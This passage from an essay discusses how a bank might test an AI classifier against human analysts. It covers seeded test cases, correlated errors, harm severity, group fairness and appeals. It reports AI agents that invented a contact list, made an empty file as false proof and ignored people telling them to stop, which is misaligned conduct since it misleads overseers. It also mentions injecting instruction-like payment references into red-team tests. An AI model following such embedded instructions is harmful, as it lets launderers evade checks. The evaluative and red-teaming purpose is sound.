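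The company could measure how well system owners catch dangerous commands by planting some among their approval prompts without telling them which, with a safeguard that stops the planted commands from running. Suppose 20 owners each receive five prompts a day, and one prompt a week is planted. In 20 weeks they would judge 400 planted commands. If they caught 80%, the confidence interval would extend about four points either way. Some planted commands should be ambiguous, with the danger depending on what the user asked for, because the owner's knowledge is most useful in those cases. The company could also measure how often owners block harmless commands by checking their refusals of genuine prompts.

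An owner's overall catch rate matters less than how many of the classifier's misses she catches. In Anthropic's test, people caught 6 of its 116 misses. If owners had caught half of them, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89% to about 94.5%. That improvement could easily justify a few minutes of an owner's day if one bad command might destroy the company's records.

Planting commands at random would be a poor way to measure how often an owner catches what the classifier misses. A classifier that misses 11% would allow only about 44 of the 400 planted commands, and an owner who caught half of those might have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. The company should first run the classifier on several thousand invented commands, then plant more of the ones it wrongly allows.

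## Errors that an average comparison hides

How much a system owner adds to an AI classifier depends on which commands each gets wrong, and their miss rates don't show that.

### Five similar transactions

Suppose a launderer sends five similar transactions through the invented bank, and each goes to a different analyst who misses 10% of suspicious cases. If the analysts' errors are independent, the chance that all five transactions pass is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Suppose a single AI model reviews all five instead. It catches 90% of laundering patterns every time and never catches the other 10%. If the launderer happens to use one of the patterns it misses, all five transactions pass, so the chance is 0.1, or 10,000 times as high.

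The analysts and the AI both miss one transaction in ten on average. But the analysts will almost certainly catch at least one of the five, and one catch may be enough to make the bank look at the customer's other payments.

Human teams' errors aren't independent either, because the analysts took the same course and follow the same manual. Suppose they all miss the same 5% of laundering patterns, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each analyst's miss rate is still 10%, but the chance that all five transactions pass is now about 0.05, which is half the AI's figure and 5,000 times the figure for independent analysts.

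The bank can measure this overlap on both sides. If two reviewers each have a miss rate m and both miss a share b of the suspicious cases, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (b − m²) / [m(1 − m)].

A group of k reviewers then carries about as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] independent ones.

| Reviewers, each with a 10% miss rate | Chance that a second similar transaction passes if the first did | Chance that all five pass | φ | Independent reviewers that five are worth |
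|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysts | 10% | 0.00001 | 0 | 5 |
| Analysts with some shared blind spots | 53% | 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| One AI model with fixed blind spots | 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

To find b for people, the bank would give the same seeded cases to several analysts who don't confer. For the AI, it would write several variants of each scheme and count the schemes in which every variant gets through. It should make the same count for people, sending the variants to different analysts as the ordinary queue would. Forty schemes would usually show whether errors are far from independent, but telling a 10% rate of complete failure from a 5% rate would take about 430 schemes each for the analysts and the AI.

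### How much people's errors overlap, and how much AI's do

Human errors can overlap heavily. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, adding a second radiologist and a discussion of disagreements raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the second reader's misses had been independent of the first reader's, the share would have been about 87% (1 − 0.361²).

Some of those cancers were probably invisible on the images, so different readers would not have found them. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes a way to tell such cases from oversights. Experienced radiologists examined 729 cancer cases in which two colleagues had earlier reported a normal mammogram, and separated the cancers that were visible in the earlier images from those nobody could reasonably have seen. When a laundering scheme comes to light, the bank could likewise check whether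 anyone could reasonably have spotted it earlier.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured how much medical novices' errors overlapped when they diagnosed lung cancer from scans at a Chinese hospital. Individuals were right 67.8% of the time. Three-person majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if the errors had been independent. Shared errors lowered the accuracy of the votes by 5.1 percentage points. The loss was 6.4 points among novices who had AI help only during training, and 2.3 points among those who had it only while diagnosing. A bank that starts training its analysts with AI should therefore measure their shared errors again. The participants were beginners, and the researchers combined their votes afterwards, so a real committee of experienced staff might behave differently.

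Errors seem to overlap even more in panels of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. On the main data set, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0–5.8 independent ones. That comparison probably favors people, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as one.

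Adding an AI from another vendor may help less than a bank expects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large data set, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

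Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied 27 versions of one program, written independently at two universities. Each version was very reliable, but the versions failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. So a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule for a known weakness or a random sample that people review, is probably better than a second copy of the same kind of model.

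### How bad the errors are

The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on one sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, the sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. The software's record on ordinary flights would have given little warning of this failure.

In the bank's original test, the AI missed 30 cases and the existing process missed 36. If three of the AI's misses concern terrorist financing and none of the existing process's do, the AI may be the more dangerous choice. The bank should report misses separately for each level of harm, along with the number of cases at that level and a description of the worst miss.

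*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a partial model for the bank. It plants errors of graded severity in copies of real scientific papers, but its grades, such as "clear" and "blatant", seem to rank how obvious an error is. The bank should grade by harm instead, because a well-hidden scheme can be the most harmful. In that test, AI reviewers' detection rate for an error was 4.9 percentage points lower when another error in the same copy was blatant rather than clear, but the interval ran from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so there may be no such effect. The bank can avoid this possible effect by planting only one problem in each file.

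People should grade the severity of errors. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and AI models judged mistakes in descriptions of images. Only one model ranked the types of mistake as people did, and several treated wrong colours as minor when people considered them severe.

### Who bears the errors

Face-recognition software has rejected passport photos of Asian applicants because it classified their eyes as closed. The name-matching software in Huyut's sanctions test also missed many listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings.

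An overall rate can hide a gap like this in the bank's false alarms. Suppose 980 of its 9,800 harmless alerts concern customers whose names have several possible spellings. The AI flags 196 of these (20%) and 294 of the other 8,820 (3.3%), for the same total of 490. If the existing process flags 4% of both groups, switching to the AI would raise the overall rate from 4% to 5% but make false alarms five times as common for the first group. The bank should report both error rates for each group, for people as well as the AI, since the New York bail judges show that people can discriminate too.

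The same error can also affect the same person repeatedly. A shopkeeper with an unusual but lawful business might trigger an alert every month. Forty analysts would clear her in some months and flag her in others, but an AI that misreads her business could flag her every time. A useful measure is the share of wrongly flagged customers whom the reviewer wrongly flags again within a year.

If several banks use the same AI, a customer rejected by one may have nowhere else to go. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, a share the researchers call the systemic exclusion rate. If the firms had ranked people at random, the rate would have been 0.3%, though this is a harsh comparison because firms can rightly agree that someone is unsuitable.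 *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that shared algorithms make systemic exclusion more likely, and finds it a stronger objection that one algorithm is informationally worse than several. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) supports that objection with a mathematical model in which organisations that all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. A bank can't detect this from its own miss rate, so a regulator would have to compare decisions across banks.

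### Strange errors, fast errors and exploited ones

Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 public experiment in which AI agents from several companies worked together to organise an event. One agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a plausible name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

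Human teams chase false leads too, but few would keep searching after several people had told them to stop. To find errors like this, the bank can report the AI's error rate on only the cases that all its specialists judged correctly. Someone should also read a sample of the errors, because the rate won't show whether they are bizarre.

A small fault can cause a large loss when a system acts quickly. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Automated emails had mentioned the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them.

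The bank handles about 1,200 alerts a day, 24 of them suspicious. Suppose an update causes the AI to clear one type of case that makes up a tenth of the suspicious alerts. If the bank notices after 20 working days, it will have missed about 48 extra cases. A single analyst with the same misunderstanding would have missed about one. The bank should therefore report how many wrong decisions a fault causes before somebody stops it. It can estimate this by inserting a set of faulty decisions into the monitoring data and timing the response.

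Finally, criminals adapt to whoever is checking them. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and launderers have split deposits to stay below that figure so often that Congress made this a crime. Launderers can exploit an AI's fixed blind spot in a similar way. A launderer who gets one small test payment past the AI in the earlier table knows that the next similar one will pass. With analysts who share some blind spots, the next payment has about an even chance of passing. If half of all launderers learned to use the AI's blind spots, its miss rate would rise from 10% to 55% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%), and the bank's old test results would not show the increase.

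A blind spot that analysts share would be as useful to a launderer as one in the AI, and staff can also take bribes. The bank should pay testers to try to get money past the AI and past the analysts, then report how many schemes succeed within a fixed number of attempts and how many still work when repeated. Some attempts against the AI should use payment references written to look like instructions, which a language model might follow but an analyst would find odd.

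### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

All these tests hold the AI to a higher standard than most banks have ever applied to their staff. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to one such double standard, requiring fuller explanations from algorithms than from people. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence doesn't reveal the mental process that led to it, and she may be unaware of a prejudice that influenced her. They think an algorithm should likewise give reasons in everyday terms, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the decision. The transparency required should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision.

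Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people ask more of algorithms than of humans because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, reduces the double standard argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks especially weak, because if people and AI are equally opaque, one could reasonably demand more transparency from both.

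The scale of AI decisions is another difficulty. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also affect millions of people, and that higher stakes justify a higher standard for people and machines alike. But by that principle, an AI that decides 288,000 alerts a year should face a stricter standard than an analyst who decides 7,200. The AI is more comparable to the manual that all 40 analysts follow, which anyone at the bank can read.

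The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a stricter demand on algorithms because, they argue, everyday reasons can leave out the cause of a fault. In everyday terms, the Boeing software "believed" that the plane was climbing, but only its design shows that it depended on one sensor. People choose that design and can change it, so they bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some neural networks combine their inputs in ways that no everyday reason describes. A plain-language explanation can then only approximate the process, and nobody can check whether it is faithful.

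The argument about faults holds for anyone who has to approve or repair the system. It gives a customer much less reason to ask for design details, since she mainly needs to know which fact to dispute. The argument about unfaithful explanations is strong. In the Bitcoin monitoring system, for example, the written verdicts mostly justified what a fixed rule had already decided. But people also decide first and look for reasons afterwards, as Zerilli and colleagues point out about judges.

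The best argument for a double standard may be that an AI is easy to test. The bank can check an AI's explanations on thousands of altered alerts, whereas an analyst would tire and start to recognise the files. Requiring these tests adds little burden, but banning every model whose workings nobody understands could mean using a less accurate one and missing more crime. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that serious enough drawbacks can override their stricter standard.

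### Accountability and appeal

If an AI wrongly closes one account in a thousand and analysts wrongly close five, using the AI means fewer customers lose their accounts by mistake. But a customer whose account the AI wrongly closed still needs someone who will look at a document that wasn't in her file and can reopen the account.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people face dismissal and fines because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines don't need such incentives. That is true of the machine, but its vendor and the managers who rely on it still have motives to cut corners. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to specific roles in advance, because several agents can each act reasonably and still cause harm together, with no single step to blame.

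As in content moderation, appeals reveal little about missed cases, and they achieve little if the person who hears them defers to the AI. Spatola argues that the power to override a system has to work in practice, and proposes testing whether people still notice its failures after long exposure to it. The person who hears appeals could also read the customer's evidence before the AI's reasons, which might reduce automation bias.

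Accountability requires a manager who answers for decisions, and appeal requires a person who can reverse them, but neither requires a person to make every decision.

### When matching people is not enough

Matching the human baseline should not be enough to deploy an AI system if any of these conditions holds:

- The existing process is too weak to defend, or the system fails a fixed legal or safety limit.
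- Its misses follow patterns that an outsider could find and reuse, and no different kind of check covers them.
- It does worse than people on the most harmful cases, or the test included too few of them to tell.
- It would shift errors onto a particular group, or onto the same people again and again.
- The organisation could not detect and stop a fault before the number of wrong decisions passed a limit agreed in advance.
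- The people affected have nobody to appeal to who can reverse the decision, or no named person is answerable for the system.
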